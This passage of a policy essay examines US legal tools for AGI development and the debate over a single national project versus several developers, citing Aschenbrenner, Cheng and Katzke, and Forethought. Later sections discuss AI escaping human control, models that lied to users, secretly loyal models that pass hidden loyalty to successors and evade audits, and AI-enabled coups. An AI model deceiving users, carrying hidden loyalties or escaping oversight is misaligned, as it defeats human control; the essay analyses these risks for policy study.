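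Title VII also allows voluntary agreements, in which competitors work together on a defence problem at the government's invitation. Antitrust law normally makes such cooperation risky, but participants can use the agreement as a legal defence if they are sued or prosecuted. The attorney general must first find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would work. In June 2026 Trump invoked the power for munitions makers. According to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*, officials wanted companies from across the industry to discuss weaknesses in their supply chains. Defense Daily's *Trump Leverages Defense Production Act To Boost Munitions Collaboration Within Industry* reports nine months of planning.

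Frontier developers could use an agreement of this kind to share warnings about theft or to coordinate security standards. Its main attraction over a merger is that several companies would remain. But they would compete less, and the leading developers could agree on standards that a smaller rival cannot afford to meet. Joining is voluntary, so an agreement cannot oblige a developer to provide its model.

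### An expiry date in December

Most of the Act expires unless Congress renews it, which Congress has done at least 53 times. It lapsed from October 1990 to August 1991, and again in October and November 2025. Two extensions then carried it to 30 September 2026. In September, Congress extended it to 11 December 2026 with one sentence in a temporary funding law (Congressional Record, 2026). The Senate passed that law 90 to 6 and the House 370 to 48, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*.

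Congress has therefore extended the Act without passing the five-year renewal in the House bill. It included one of the earlier extensions in the annual defence act, but The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) describes the future of this year's defence act as uncertain after the midterm elections.

If the Act lapsed again, the president would lose most of the powers in Titles I and III, including the power to compel companies. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists four provisions that do not expire. They include the one on voluntary agreements, so competitors could still cooperate, and the one that protects companies from liability when they obey an order.

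### Rights in data and inventions

A government that pays for research does not usually own the result. The company keeps title to its software and technical data, and the state gets a licence. For software developed for the Pentagon, the licence depends by default on who paid for the development:

| Who paid | The Pentagon's default rights |
|---|---|
| The state paid for everything | Unlimited rights: it may use, change, publish or pass on the software |
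| Both paid | Government-purpose rights: it may use the software and give it to other contractors for government work; normally these become unlimited rights after five years |
| The company paid for everything | Restricted rights: it may run the software within narrow limits, with little freedom to share it |

When the government buys commercial software, it gets the licence the company usually offers the public, as far as federal law allows. The two sides can negotiate different terms.

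Under the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, a contractor can keep the patent on an invention that it conceived or first made work under a federal contract. The act at first covered small firms and non-profits, and presidential policy later extended its terms to large companies. The government receives a permanent, free licence to use the invention or have others use it on the government's behalf. An agency can also force the owner to license the invention to others, for example if the owner is not using it, but no agency has ever done so. Even without these rights, the government can use any American patent and leave the owner to sue for compensation. This power helps little with a frontier model, because much of what a rival would need is secret rather than patented.

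Suppose a developer spends $2 billion of its own money training a model, and the army then pays it $20 million to tune the model on maintenance records. The army keeps its rights in the records it supplied and gets unlimited rights in any separate tuning software it fully paid for. The original model remains a commercial product under the company's licence.

Rights in the tuned model depend partly on how the developer tunes it. The developer can store the changes in a separate file, often called an adapter, which works only with the original weights. The army would have unlimited rights in the adapter, but they would be of little use without the developer. If the developer adjusts all of the original weights, nobody can separate the publicly funded part from the privately funded part. The army could then argue that the whole tuned model had mixed funding, and that it may therefore give the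 model to another contractor for government work. The default rights for mixed funding are the same whatever the public share, so the army could make this argument even if it had paid only 1 per cent.

The developer would answer that it had only adapted a commercial product and that its ordinary licence still applies. The law is also uncertain because officials defined software and technical data before anyone sold large AI models, and weights do not fit neatly into either category. A careful developer will insist on a separate file or its own licence before it takes the money, and a careful army will ask for a copy that it can run without the company. Legal rights in weights are of little use during a dispute if the weights are on somebody else's computer.

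### Other transaction agreements

The Pentagon can avoid these default rules and most other procurement rules by signing an "other transaction" agreement. Congress gave NASA the power to sign such agreements in 1958, and gave the Pentagon a similar power for research in 1989 and for prototypes in 1993. The Pentagon's powers are now in sections 4021 and 4022 of title 10 of the US Code and, unlike the Defense Production Act, do not need regular renewal.

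Section 4021 covers basic, applied and advanced research. As far as practicable, the government should pay no more than the other parties together. Section 4022 covers prototypes and can lead all the way to production:

1. The department publishes a problem, such as sorting intelligence reports, and companies reply with short proposals. The law asks for as much competition as is practicable.
2. Officials choose one or more companies, often after a demonstration.
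3. The two sides negotiate the payments, the data rights and the terms of use. A "nontraditional" contractor or non-profit research body must play a significant part, or all the significant participants must be small or nontraditional firms, or the private side must pay at least a third. A senior official can also approve an exception.
4. The company builds and tests the prototype. The law's definition includes a pilot or a new military application of commercial technology, so a trial of an existing chatbot can qualify.
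5. If the company completes the project successfully, the department can give it a production contract without a new competition, provided that it held one at the start.

A "nontraditional" firm is, roughly, one that has not recently held a defence contract under the full federal cost-accounting rules, so even a technology company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can qualify. The Pentagon used prototype agreements for its first contracts with frontier developers in 2025.

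This route mainly saves time. The Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, aims to reach an agreement in 60 to 90 days. The company avoids much of the special accounting and certified cost data that keep newcomers out of defence work. The company can also negotiate limits on how the government uses its model, and the government can ask for an "all lawful uses" clause, which would allow any use the law permits.

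The same exemptions remove a good deal of oversight. Officials receive less information about the company's costs, and losing bidders have fewer ways to object. GAO will consider whether the department was allowed to use this kind of agreement, but will not normally review its choice of company. Federal courts have disagreed about how much they can review. For agreements above $5 million, GAO may examine the company's records unless the company has given no government body such access in the past year. That exception probably covers many of the newcomers that Congress hoped to attract.

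Competition is most at risk when a prototype moves into production. In 2018 the army planned a production agreement worth up to $950 million with the cloud-services firm REAN after a far smaller prototype. The Pentagon then cut the limit to $65 million. Oracle, a competitor, protested, and GAO upheld the protest because the prototype agreement had not provided for production and because REAN had not finished the whole prototype. Congress has since relaxed the rule on announcing follow-on work in advance. A developer that wins a small prototype agreement may therefore get a very large contract that its rivals cannot bid on. The Pentagon can avoid this by running several prototypes at once and moving more than one into production.

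### Who can say no

The tools differ in who has to agree before the executive can use them, and in what they are likely to do to the number of developers:

| Tool | Does the company have to agree? | What does the president need from Congress? | What can a court do? | Effect on the number of developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking property | No | A statute that allows the taking | Stop it if there is no such statute, otherwise award money | Could leave one state-held model |
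| Priority order | No | Nothing more while the Act is in force | Decide whether the order fits the Act | Little direct effect |
| Allocation | No | Nothing more while the Act is in force | Decide whether the order fits the Act | Can starve some developers of computing capacity |
| Production funding | Yes | Money, and approval of large projects unless he waives it | Little, since few people could sue | Depends on how many companies he funds |
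| Demand for information | No | Nothing more while the Act is in force | Limit an excessive demand | Little direct effect |
| Voluntary agreement | Yes | Nothing more | Hear antitrust cases, in which members have a defence | Keeps companies separate but reduces competition |
| Other transaction agreement | Yes | Money | Review the award, within disputed limits | Lets new suppliers in, but production can lock in one |

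Other transaction agreements and production funding seem the most useful for keeping several developers, because officials can spread the money among companies and each company can decline. Government-purpose rights can also help by letting a second contractor take over software when the first one leaves. None of these tools guarantees several suppliers, because an official who wants only one can use the same contracts and subsidies to favour a single company.

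Title I of the Defense Production Act gives the executive the most freedom to act alone. A company can challenge an order in court, but it must obey in the meantime or risk prosecution, unless a judge suspends the order. The steel companies whose mills Truman seized in 1952 were in a better position because he had no statute behind him. A president who issues a priority order claims authority that Congress has already given, so the dispute is only about how far that authority goes. Congress's most regular check on these powers is the Act's expiry date, but it has usually extended the Act.

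## 2024: proposals for a single national project and the gradual alternative

The government could use the same contracts and legal powers to support several AGI developers or to gather them into one project. The debate over which it would choose became much more detailed in June 2024, when Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, published a series of essays called *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that the national security agencies would take charge. Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke disagreed in *Soft Nationalization* that August. In November, a commission that advises Congress recommended a national AGI programme.

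### Aschenbrenner's forecast

Aschenbrenner was mainly concerned with superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, which he expected soon after AGI. In *IV. The Project*, his essay on the government's role, he estimated that people in Washington would become frightened around 2026 or 2027, perhaps after an AI system hacked critical infrastructure or helped a novice make a biological weapon. He estimated that a government project would be under way between late 2026 and 2028, and that superintelligence would exist by 2030. He compared the government's change of mood to early 2020, when Congress went within weeks from inaction on Covid to spending more than 10 per cent of GDP.

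He thought outright nationalisation was possible but expected something less direct. The leading developers might "voluntarily" merge (the quotation marks are his), or they might form a joint venture with the government and the big cloud companies through defence contracts. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power. He suggested the relationship might resemble the Pentagon's with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. But Boeing and Lockheed Martin are separate firms that bid against each other, so the comparison supports close contracting better than a merger.

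One of Aschenbrenner's main reasons for a government project was the risk of theft. He thought that no private company could protect its model weights if stealing them became Chinese intelligence's top priority, and that the state would have to vet and constantly monitor researchers, restrict their freedom to leave, and guard the data centres. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) quotes his prediction that key AGI breakthroughs would leak to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in June 2026, but outsiders would struggle to check the prediction because neither thieves nor victims have much reason to publicise a theft. He also wrote that security alone was, in some sense, enough to make a government project necessary. This seems too strong, given Forethought's point that the state could require strong security at several companies.

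His second reason was the race with China. He thought a lead of a few months might decide a war, so he wanted the United States and its allies to pool their scientists and chips. They would use their lead to stop other countries from building superintelligence, while offering those countries its peaceful benefits. The need to pool resources is a reason to merge the companies, because rivals each use computing power on similar training runs.

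His third argument concerned safety during very rapid progress. He expected AI systems to make a decade's advances in about a year once they could do AI research, while controlling systems smarter than their makers remained an unsolved problem. He imagined officials with ambiguous test results deciding whether to delay the next training run by three months, just as intelligence reports suggest that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. Companies competing for customers might not wait. A single project could use part of its lead over China for safety work without losing to an American rival. This is probably his best argument for one project, because security help and ordinary contracts would not stop companies from racing each other. He admitted he was not confident the government would be competent.

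Aschenbrenner also feared that a chief executive with superintelligence could overthrow the government without the cooperation of staff, because AI would have replaced most of them. He trusted the state more, since laws, courts and generals who refuse illegal orders have long restrained it. But AI could also replace the soldiers who might refuse such orders. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought later made this danger central to their case against a single project.

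He described his main claim as a forecast, but he also called the project "the only sane one" of the available options, so the essay is also a recommendation. As safeguards, he wanted Congress involved and suggested that the Senate confirm the project's key officials, because the Manhattan Project's leaders had kept their work secret from most of Congress.

### The commission's recommendation

The November proposal was much shorter. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations* (2024) describes the "Manhattan Project-like program" in one paragraph, with two specific measures. Congress would authorise and fund multiyear government contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The defence secretary would also give "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem" a DX rating, the higher of the two priority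 levels for government orders under the Defense Production Act. Suppliers must fill DX orders before all others. If the rating covered most of what AI companies buy, it would lose much of its value, since a large share of the orders would have the same top priority.

The text does not call for merging the companies or forbidding anyone else to develop AGI. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea, told Axios (2025) that it "has to be contract vehicles with AI companies" and that the commission had left the details to the executive. He pointed out that the Apollo moon programme and the Manhattan Project had also relied on contracts with industry. But the army closely directed the Manhattan Project, and Kuiken did not say whether the government should direct AGI research the same way. Despite its name, the programme could support five competing developers, or the executive could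 choose just one without a further vote.

The commission defined AGI as AI at least as good as people in every cognitive domain, and added that it would surpass "the sharpest human minds at every task". That is closer to what Aschenbrenner called superintelligence. The commission also attached no safety conditions. When Axios asked about the danger of people losing control of AGI, Kuiken acknowledged risks along the way but said he would rather the American government had the capability than the Chinese one. But it would not help for the American government to have AGI if nobody could control it.

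Cleveland (2024), in *Opening Statement of Robin Cleveland, Chairman*, noted that the commissioners had unanimously approved the whole annual report. Their support did not bind Congress, whose December 2025 defence act created a committee to plan for AGI rather than a programme to build it.

### Cheng and Katzke's alternative

Cheng and Katzke accepted that national security worries would lead the government to control AI development more closely, but they doubted that it would take over the companies. They expected officials to fear that nationalisation might waste the American lead by removing competitors, commercial incentives and a variety of technical approaches. Nationalisation would also be very difficult because Microsoft, Google and Meta were each worth over $1 trillion, and their AI laboratories were closely tied to the rest of the business. The chip maker Nvidia was worth $3 trillion.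 They thought the government could meet nearly all its security concerns with less drastic measures, which made full ownership a last resort.

They called this gradual process soft nationalisation, and listed thirteen sets of policy levers, each running from mild to intrusive:

| Set of levers | A mild form | An intrusive form |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Monitoring of key figures | Permanent officials inside the company |
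| Management | Government advisers | Government choice of executives |
| Joint projects | Single contracts | Merging key teams into a federal agency |
| Development | Reports on large training runs | A ban on large training runs |
| Customers | Lists of major customers | The state as sole distributor |
| Uses | Reports on how customers use models | Bans on particular uses |
| Computing power | Reports on chips and clusters | State ownership of clusters |
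| Staff | Security clearances | Conscription of researchers |
| Research results | Classification of some work | State ownership of intellectual property |
| Cybersecurity | Reports of incidents | Compulsory security practices and audits |
| Containment | Isolated test environments | An off switch that an agency controls |
| Shares | A minority stake | Purchase of the whole company |
| Profits | Limits on moving profits abroad | A cap on investors' returns |

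In their account, the government starts from a particular concern and combines levers until it has enough control to meet it, within what is legal and politically possible. They illustrated this with three invented scenarios. In the middle one, American intelligence learns in late 2029 that China has developed swarms of drones that can fight together without human operators. The news leaks, and the United States has no equivalent because it has mostly funded exploratory research. The government responds in five ways:

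1. It funds a large development partnership and requires companies to commit substantial resources to military AI.
2. It requires security clearances for the most important researchers.
3. It restricts the sharing of research with people outside allied countries.
4. It places representatives on the companies' boards to make sure that their work helps defence projects.
5. It requires permits to own or use the most advanced chips, because earlier export controls had not stopped smuggling.

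The measures address different parts of the problem, and none would be enough alone. For example, a partnership without clearances might let China obtain the results, and clearances alone would not produce any drones. Private investors would still own every developer, but a company that needed a permit for its chips and had an official on its board could hardly refuse the government anything important. Cheng and Katzke did not specify who in the government would issue the permits or whether Congress would have to agree, though both would greatly affect the concentration of power.

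Only their third scenario includes a full takeover. In 2035 the state buys a biotechnology start-up whose AI has made it easy to design extremely lethal viruses, and then bans private research of that kind. Because the firm is small, the state doesn't face the obstacles that they expected to protect the large developers from a takeover.

Cheng and Katzke separated forecast from recommendation more carefully than Aschenbrenner did. They said they were not advocating any of the levers or a national security approach to AI. Their only real advice was that AI safety researchers should plan for a range of government actions and not assume a sudden takeover.

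### The forecast by December 2026

By the end of 2026 the government had used several of the levers, mostly in milder forms. *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026), an opinion piece in Townhall, mentions two of the more recent cases: evaluators inside the companies, and $2.4 billion in computing power that developers pledged to the Genesis Mission, a federal science programme. The Cairo Review notes the government's stake in the chip maker Intel, and *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports President Trump's interest in a public stake in AI developers.

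| Lever | Used? | Date | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports on large training runs | Yes, then withdrawn | October 2023 to January 2025 | Biden's executive order |
| Contracts | Yes | 2025 | Pentagon prototype agreements |
| Minority stakes | In a chip maker; only discussed for frontier developers | 2025; mid-2026 | Intel; talks about AI developers |
| Early access to models | Yes, voluntary | June 2026 | Trump's executive order |
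| Limits on release | Yes, temporary | Mid-2026 | Fable 5 restriction |
| Permanent officials inside companies | Partly, with outside evaluators | September 2026 | White House accord |
| Joint research | Yes | By November 2026 | Genesis Mission pledge |
| Development licences | No | – | – |
| Full nationalisation | No | – | – |

This fits the forecast fairly well, but the forecast was easy to meet. Cheng and Katzke gave no probabilities, and their thirteen sets of levers cover most things a government could do to a company. The first row also predates their essay, and it counts slightly against their forecast because they expected control to increase steadily, whereas Trump abandoned the reporting rule. They also did not list exclusion from government business, but in 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after threatening to use the Defense Production Act, as jhallard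 recounts in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*. Cheng and Katzke mostly considered what the state might require of companies and gave little thought to how it might punish one that refused.

They also made a more specific prediction, that the United States would not slow frontier development without an international agreement that included China. This has held so far. Officials delayed access to one finished model but did not order a developer to stop training.

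Aschenbrenner's forecast runs to 2028, so it is too early to call it wrong. It also overlaps with the gradual alternative, since he allowed for a project built on defence contracts. The clearest difference is that he expected the leading developers to merge, and at the end of 2026 they were still competing. Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that it might be better if the government built AGI, but that this did not seem "super likely on the current trajectory". Full nationalisation had at least come up in Congress by then, in a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn that, according to The Cairo Review, refers to "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for superintelligence.

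### Drift and speed

Critics of the gradual route worry that it could lead to full state control that nobody decided on. Kalash writes that nationalisation "rarely begins with a flag being planted on private property". It starts with shares, subsidies, export controls and companies' dependence on government purchases. Each step has its own justification, and officials can take many of them by contract or executive order, so voters and legislators may never get a clear proposal to reject. A single project that cost trillions would at least need money from Congress. The Cairo Review expects soft nationalisation to advance more through improvised responses to crises than through legislation. Klaassen (2026), in *The Invisible Hand Wasn’t Meant to Be Held by the State*, sees a similar pattern outside AI, where Washington has acquired stakes in 40 companies with no plan to sell them.

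The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) goes further and treats hard and soft nationalisation as two forms of the same mistake. That objection depends on how broadly nationalisation is defined. Most industries report to regulators, but people don't call them nationalised, and Cheng and Katzke conceded in discussion of their essay that the label is a poor fit for monitoring and oversight.

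They answer the worry about drift by distinguishing control from ownership. The government mainly wants a say over weapons, cyber operations and what reaches China, and it can have that while leaving most commercial uses alone. Owning the companies would then add little except legal and political trouble. This makes a formal takeover less likely, but power could still become concentrated, because the government could acquire decisive control without ownership. It is more reassuring that controls can be removed, as the reporting rule was in 2025. However, a new president removed that rule with a signature, and a government stake in a company or a classified system that depends on one company's model would be harder to undo.

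The other worry is that gradual measures would be too slow if AI progress were sudden. Aschenbrenner dismissed regulation because he expected the situation to change every week. The obstacles to nationalisation that Cheng and Katzke described are also open to doubt, since a government that believed superintelligence was a year away would probably go ahead despite the effect on Nvidia's share price.

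They replied that politicians were unlikely to go from ordinary regulation to a complete takeover within a couple of months, even if AI advanced very quickly. Government involvement would more likely grow over two to five years, and whether it ended in a complete takeover would depend partly on how well the early levers worked. This is a plausible prediction about politicians, but it does not show that the levers would work in time. A single project might not work in time either. Aschenbrenner himself wanted it to start a couple of years before superintelligence, so that it could secure the weights, brief officials and build a working merged laboratory, and he expected chaos if the government stepped in only at the end.

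The gradual route is weaker in a sudden crisis because several developers would have to slow down together. Of the levers Cheng and Katzke listed, a ban on large training runs would do this most directly. They reserved it for extreme situations and forecast that the government would not use it to slow American development unless China agreed to slow down too.

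## The argument from concentration of power, 2024 to 2026

Cheng and Katzke forecast that the government would leave AGI development with several companies. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson asked whether it should, in their research note published by Forethought in December 2024. They compared one Western AGI project with several on three points: racing, the theft of model weights, and the concentration of power. They concluded that one project would probably be worse, mainly because of the power it would hold, but they were far from certain.

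Forethought explained in the online discussion of its note that "centralisation" meant having only one project that does pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of making a model. Under this definition, a government could license every large training run without centralising development, as long as several companies could get licences. Forethought used "Western" to mean mostly American, because it expected AGI to arrive before developers outside the United States and China could catch up.

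### Racing

A single project could slow down for safety without losing to a domestic rival. Forethought expects this benefit to be smaller than it looks, because teams inside one project can also race each other and regulation can restrain competing companies. Rivals also have some reasons to compete on safety. They can examine each other's systems, publish safety research to look more responsible, and sell safer products where customers want and can recognise them.

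The point about customers has not held up well. After OpenAI released its o3 model in 2025, a critic in the discussion under Forethought's note observed that several companies had released models that blatantly lied, and that many customers had switched to them anyway because they were more capable. A reply that appears to be Davidson's accepted this but doubted that a government-led project would do much better by default. Its writer had also become more worried about racing, and now thought that two projects were probably better than either one or six. This is a significant concession because it favors having a few developers over having as many as possible.

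The effect of a single project on the race with China depends on the size of the American lead. A country that is well ahead can slow down with less risk of being overtaken, so merging the companies' computing power might reduce racing by making the United States faster. But China might merge its own developers in response, perhaps more efficiently. Bureaucracy or having fewer independent ideas might hold back the American project, and China might try to delay it, for example by blockading Taiwan. A president who had merged the companies to beat China would also struggle to explain why the merged project should stop for three months. This is a good reason to doubt that officials would use part of the lead for safety, as Aschenbrenner wanted.

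### Theft of model weights

One project would be easier to guard than several of the same total size. But Forethought points out that some weaknesses, such as the number of staff and buildings, increase with total size rather than with the number of projects. A single project that grew much larger than the separate companies combined could therefore be more exposed than they were.

The critic in the discussion was more worried about differences between companies. A government project would probably invest at least as much in security as the average company, but a thief can choose the company that invests least. Some made-up numbers show how demanding this is. Suppose China has a 50 per cent chance of stealing the weights of a single project. If three companies have comparable models and independent defences, and each has a probability p of losing its weights, the chance that at least one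 loses them is

1 − (1 − p)³

To keep this at 50 per cent, p must be about 21 per cent, so each company has to be much harder to steal from than the single project. This is possible if China puts less effort into stealing from each one, or if the state provides or requires better security, as it began to do in 2026.

Centralisation might protect better against ordinary thieves than against China. Fewer groups would be able to break in, but China would still be able to, and it would have a stronger motive.

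### Three ways in which one project concentrates power

A single project would take over its rivals' chips and researchers, and no competitor would remain to expose its misconduct. It would also lose a commercial reason to show that its models serve their users and not only their maker.

People outside a single state-run project would have less access to advanced AI, because the project could withhold its best model without losing customers. Forethought means future systems far more capable than chatbots, so people without access might have very little influence over anything important.

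Closer integration with the government would give the project some of the state's other resources and make the two less independent of each other. A government can restrain a company, and a company that the government needs can sometimes restrain it, but neither restraint works well if the same few people run both.

Congress could require a single project to supply many companies that compete to sell access, forbid it to lobby politicians or invest in the media, and make it publish what its systems can do. Hadshar and Davidson think such safeguards would help, but trust them less than competition, because a company has to keep selling to stay in business, while a government can usually repeal its own rules. They had not seen a plan that would reliably bind the project once it had enormous power.

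Forethought also mentions two effects that would favour a single project. Fierce competition might give a chief executive an excuse to skip the checks that would reveal a secret loyalty. And if several American companies would otherwise leave China far behind, a slower single project might keep power more evenly divided between the two countries, although Forethought puts little weight on this.

### A tentative verdict

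Hadshar and Davidson were fairly confident only that a single project would reduce racing among Western companies and concentrate power more. They could not say how large either effect would be. They thought centralisation "probably net bad" and said readers should not be very confident that it would be good.

They listed several ways they might be wrong. Security might be achievable for one project but not for several. Regulation might fail to restrain rival companies. China might lack the chips to speed up, in which case a merger would lengthen the American lead. Someone might design a single project with reliable checks.

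Their conclusion depends heavily on how likely they think AI systems are to escape human control. They put the risk of catastrophe from this below 10 per cent. If having one project reduced that risk by a fifth, it would lower a 10 per cent risk by two percentage points, a benefit that a modest increase in the risk of dictatorship could cancel out. It would lower a 50 per cent risk by ten points, which would make several projects much harder to justify.

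Forethought also expects the choice between the two arrangements to matter less than how well either one is done. Good versions of both need a competent government, either to run the project or to regulate the companies. This weakens the case for centralising, because a government that could safely run a single project could probably also regulate three or four companies well.

### Is a single project inevitable?

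The comparison would hardly matter if a single project were coming anyway. Some people expect rising costs to eliminate all developers but one. Hadshar and Davidson reply that if revenue from AGI is more than double the cost of training it, a second project can enter and still cover its costs. More generally, if n projects share a yearly revenue R equally and each has yearly costs of C, all of them survive when

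R/n ≥ C

With a revenue of $300 billion and costs of $100 billion each, three projects survive. A fourth would reduce everyone's share to $75 billion.

The result is less reassuring once costs rise. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report on how a small group could use AI to seize power, put the growth of development costs at the frontier at 2.5 times a year. If revenue only doubles each year, the number of survivors soon falls:

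| Year | Total revenue | Cost of each project | Revenue divided by cost | Projects that survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $300bn | $100bn | 3.0 | 3 |
| After one year | $600bn | $250bn | 2.4 | 2 |
| After two years | $1,200bn | $625bn | 1.9 | 1 |

If revenue also grew 2.5 times a year, all three would survive. The number of developers therefore depends on whether revenue keeps up with costs, which nobody can know in advance.

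The equal shares are also unrealistic. If the three companies at the start had 60, 30 and 10 per cent of the market, they would earn $180 billion, $90 billion and $30 billion, and only the largest would cover its costs. Price competition would also shrink total revenue. But investors can cover losses for years if they expect large profits later.

Even when three companies can survive, they have a strong reason to merge. Three equal companies with combined annual revenue of $300 billion and combined costs of $300 billion make no profit, while one company with the same revenue would make $200 billion. Hadshar and Davidson acknowledge that one project may be cheaper overall, but expect competition to produce more innovation and antitrust law to prevent a monopoly. Antitrust law only works if the government enforces it. Government contracts could keep a fourth company in business, but four equal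 companies would each need another $25 billion a year to break even, or $100 billion in total, which is a third of what all their other customers pay.

Others expect one company to win a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to overpower all rivals, once AI systems can do AI research and improve themselves. To prevent this, Forethought suggests outside oversight of the leading company and requiring it to sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best. The company would also have to sell other developers the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute used for its best model. Effective compute is the amount of computing used in training, adjusted for better methods. For example, a method that gets the same result from a third of the computing triples effective compute.

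If effective compute grows by a factor g each year, the time needed for tenfold growth is

ln 10 / ln g years

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar give a threefold yearly gain from better methods. If developers also use five times as much computing each year, then g = 3 × 5 = 15, and the permitted lead is 0.85 years, or about ten months. With g = 5, it would be about 17 months. The calculation also assumes that growth is steady, the leader sells the weights immediately, and the buyers have enough chips to run the model.

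Steady growth is the least safe of these assumptions. Davidson estimated a 40 per cent chance that, in the first four months after AI takes over AI research, better software alone would bring three years' worth of progress at recent rates. Progress would then be nine times as fast, and the permitted lead would shrink from ten months to about five weeks. The rule would adjust automatically, but lawyers and officials would not work any faster. If each sale took two months to complete, then at the ordinary rate of progress the leader would by the end be about 16 times ahead of the model it was selling. At nine times that rate, it would be about 580 times ahead.

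The rule would also put copies of nearly the best weights in several more places where spies could look for them. A buyer with a tenth of the leader's chips could run only about a tenth as many copies. The rule would probably keep rivals closer than they would otherwise be, but it would work only if it were enforced quickly at the most difficult moment.

The remaining argument for inevitability is that the government will want control for national security reasons. Hadshar and Davidson agree that it will want to be heavily involved, but reply in a single sentence that it could achieve this through defence contracts and public-private partnerships. This is a good answer for using, testing and protecting AI, since the state can do all three with several companies. It is weaker if officials want to stop dangerous development altogether, because a contract binds only the company that signs it.

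### Coups, and whether several contractors would prevent them

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways in which AI could help a small group, or one person, stage a coup, even in an established democracy. Each of these depends on AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as strategy, hacking and weapons design. The authors recommend that governments buy military AI from several independent providers, but this would help against some dangers much more than others.

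A leader might replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are openly loyal to him. In one of the report's examples, an army facing a foreign threat hurriedly buys robots that must follow both the law and the head of state. Nobody specifies which takes priority, so the robots sometimes carry out illegal orders. Using several contractors would do little to prevent this if the army gave them all the same specification, since every company's robots would then obey the same person.

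A contractor would help prevent a concentration of power if it could refuse government work. Davidson and colleagues want contracts to give both sides real bargaining power, including a veto over particularly dangerous projects. They expect such terms to be fairly durable because a government cannot change a contract alone. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026 soon tested that expectation. Davidson and colleagues also want the state to divide military command so that no one person controls enough AI systems to stage a coup.

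A coup may need only a small force. The authors cite one in Dahomey in 1967 that needed 60 troops and one in Ghana in 1981 that needed ten. Such coups succeed when the rest of the army does not intervene. An army that buys its machines equally from five suppliers is therefore safe from one supplier's machines only if the other four suppliers' machines would resist, and they might do nothing if they simply wait for orders.

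Having several contractors helps most against secret loyalties. A chief executive could tell a company's AI systems to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him, and those models would pass the loyalty on to later ones. In the paper's fictional example, the director of a government project does this after replacing his researchers with AI. No outside developer is skilled enough to find the loyalty, and he takes over once the army depends on his systems. Rival developers with similar skills might have found it, and they could have used their own systems to monitor his.

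This protection has two limits. First, contractors may be less independent than they look. If three arms companies all use the same developer's model to write their software, a hidden loyalty in that model could reach all three products. An army would therefore have to check which AI its suppliers had used, as well as how many suppliers it had. Second, auditors need access. The paper cites an experiment in which teams searched a model for a hidden objective planted by researchers. Teams with access to the training data found it, while a team that could only question the model did not. Companies rarely show competitors their training data, so a rival's expertise may be of little use unless an independent auditor or the government can inspect that data on everyone's behalf.

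The third danger is exclusive access, in which a few people have much better AI than everyone else. Having several developers of similar ability would prevent any one of them from monopolising advanced AI, but it would not stop a chief executive from reserving the best system for personal use, or a president from demanding every company's most powerful model while the public used weaker ones. Developers already use models internally for months before releasing them, and if progress speeds up, those months could give them a very large advantage.

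To prevent this, Davidson and colleagues want different people to have access to different AI capabilities. They would share strategic advice widely, give hacking tools first to people who protect important systems, and keep weapons research restricted but supervised by several government bodies, including the legislature. Such sharing is easier when more than one company can provide access, but the number of suppliers would make little difference if all access went through a single office in the executive.

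### More projects, more chances of a dangerous system

Having more developers also creates more opportunities for mistakes. The critic in the discussion under Forethought's note compared building AGI to drawing balls from an urn, some good and some catastrophic. If each project had an independent 5 per cent chance of building a system that escaped human control, the chance that at least one of n projects did so would be 1 − 0.95ⁿ, or 5 per cent for one project, 14 per cent for three and 26 per cent for six. The critic also assumed that attack is easier than defence, so that one hostile system could do more harm than several good ones could prevent.

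Hadshar and Davidson replied that having more projects also means more attempts to solve the problem. They would rather have five projects, two of which succeed, than one project with a two in five chance of success. A company with a reliable method could share it, use its AI to test other companies' systems, or at least show regulators that safe development was possible. The critic doubted that companies would share such valuable secrets with competitors.

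Both sides assume in their calculations that projects succeed or fail independently. But developers use similar methods and hire each other's staff, so a flaw in one model probably exists in others. If all six projects had the same flaws, running six instead of one would not raise the risk above 5 per cent, but the other five would offer no protection if the failure occurred. Partial similarity therefore weakens both arguments.

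Davidson guessed that, for the next few years, one responsible project would do more good than one careless project would do harm. But he thought this could easily reverse once AI could design weapons capable of ending the world. In that case, the best number of developers would fall as AI improved. A government that had started with several developers would need a way to stop the careless ones, such as a body that had to approve training runs for much more capable models. The critic regarded such strict control as a form of centralisation.

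### Are companies accountable enough?

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers a future in which competing projects no longer restrain each other. The first project to build AGI has to decide whose instructions the AGI will follow. If the AGI then improves itself very quickly, that project could automate most of the economy, disarm other countries and prevent anyone else from catching up, which would in effect make it a world government.

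A company would be badly suited to that role. Its owners designed its rules for running a business, and nobody has tested them on political power. A chief executive might outwit or ignore the board, and even if the board kept control, it would answer to a few large shareholders. Voters can at least remove a democratic government. The paper therefore favours a first project that governments lead. It adds that a government would probably seize a company that became this powerful anyway, and would then have to set up a project in a hurry.

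A private company might be safer than a government project. Forethought concedes that a company is the least likely developer to become a world government, because its own government is stronger and can monitor it and take it over. A government project has no comparable domestic check unless courts and legislators keep some control of it. Forethought therefore prefers a project led by several democracies, where the others could resist if one became authoritarian.

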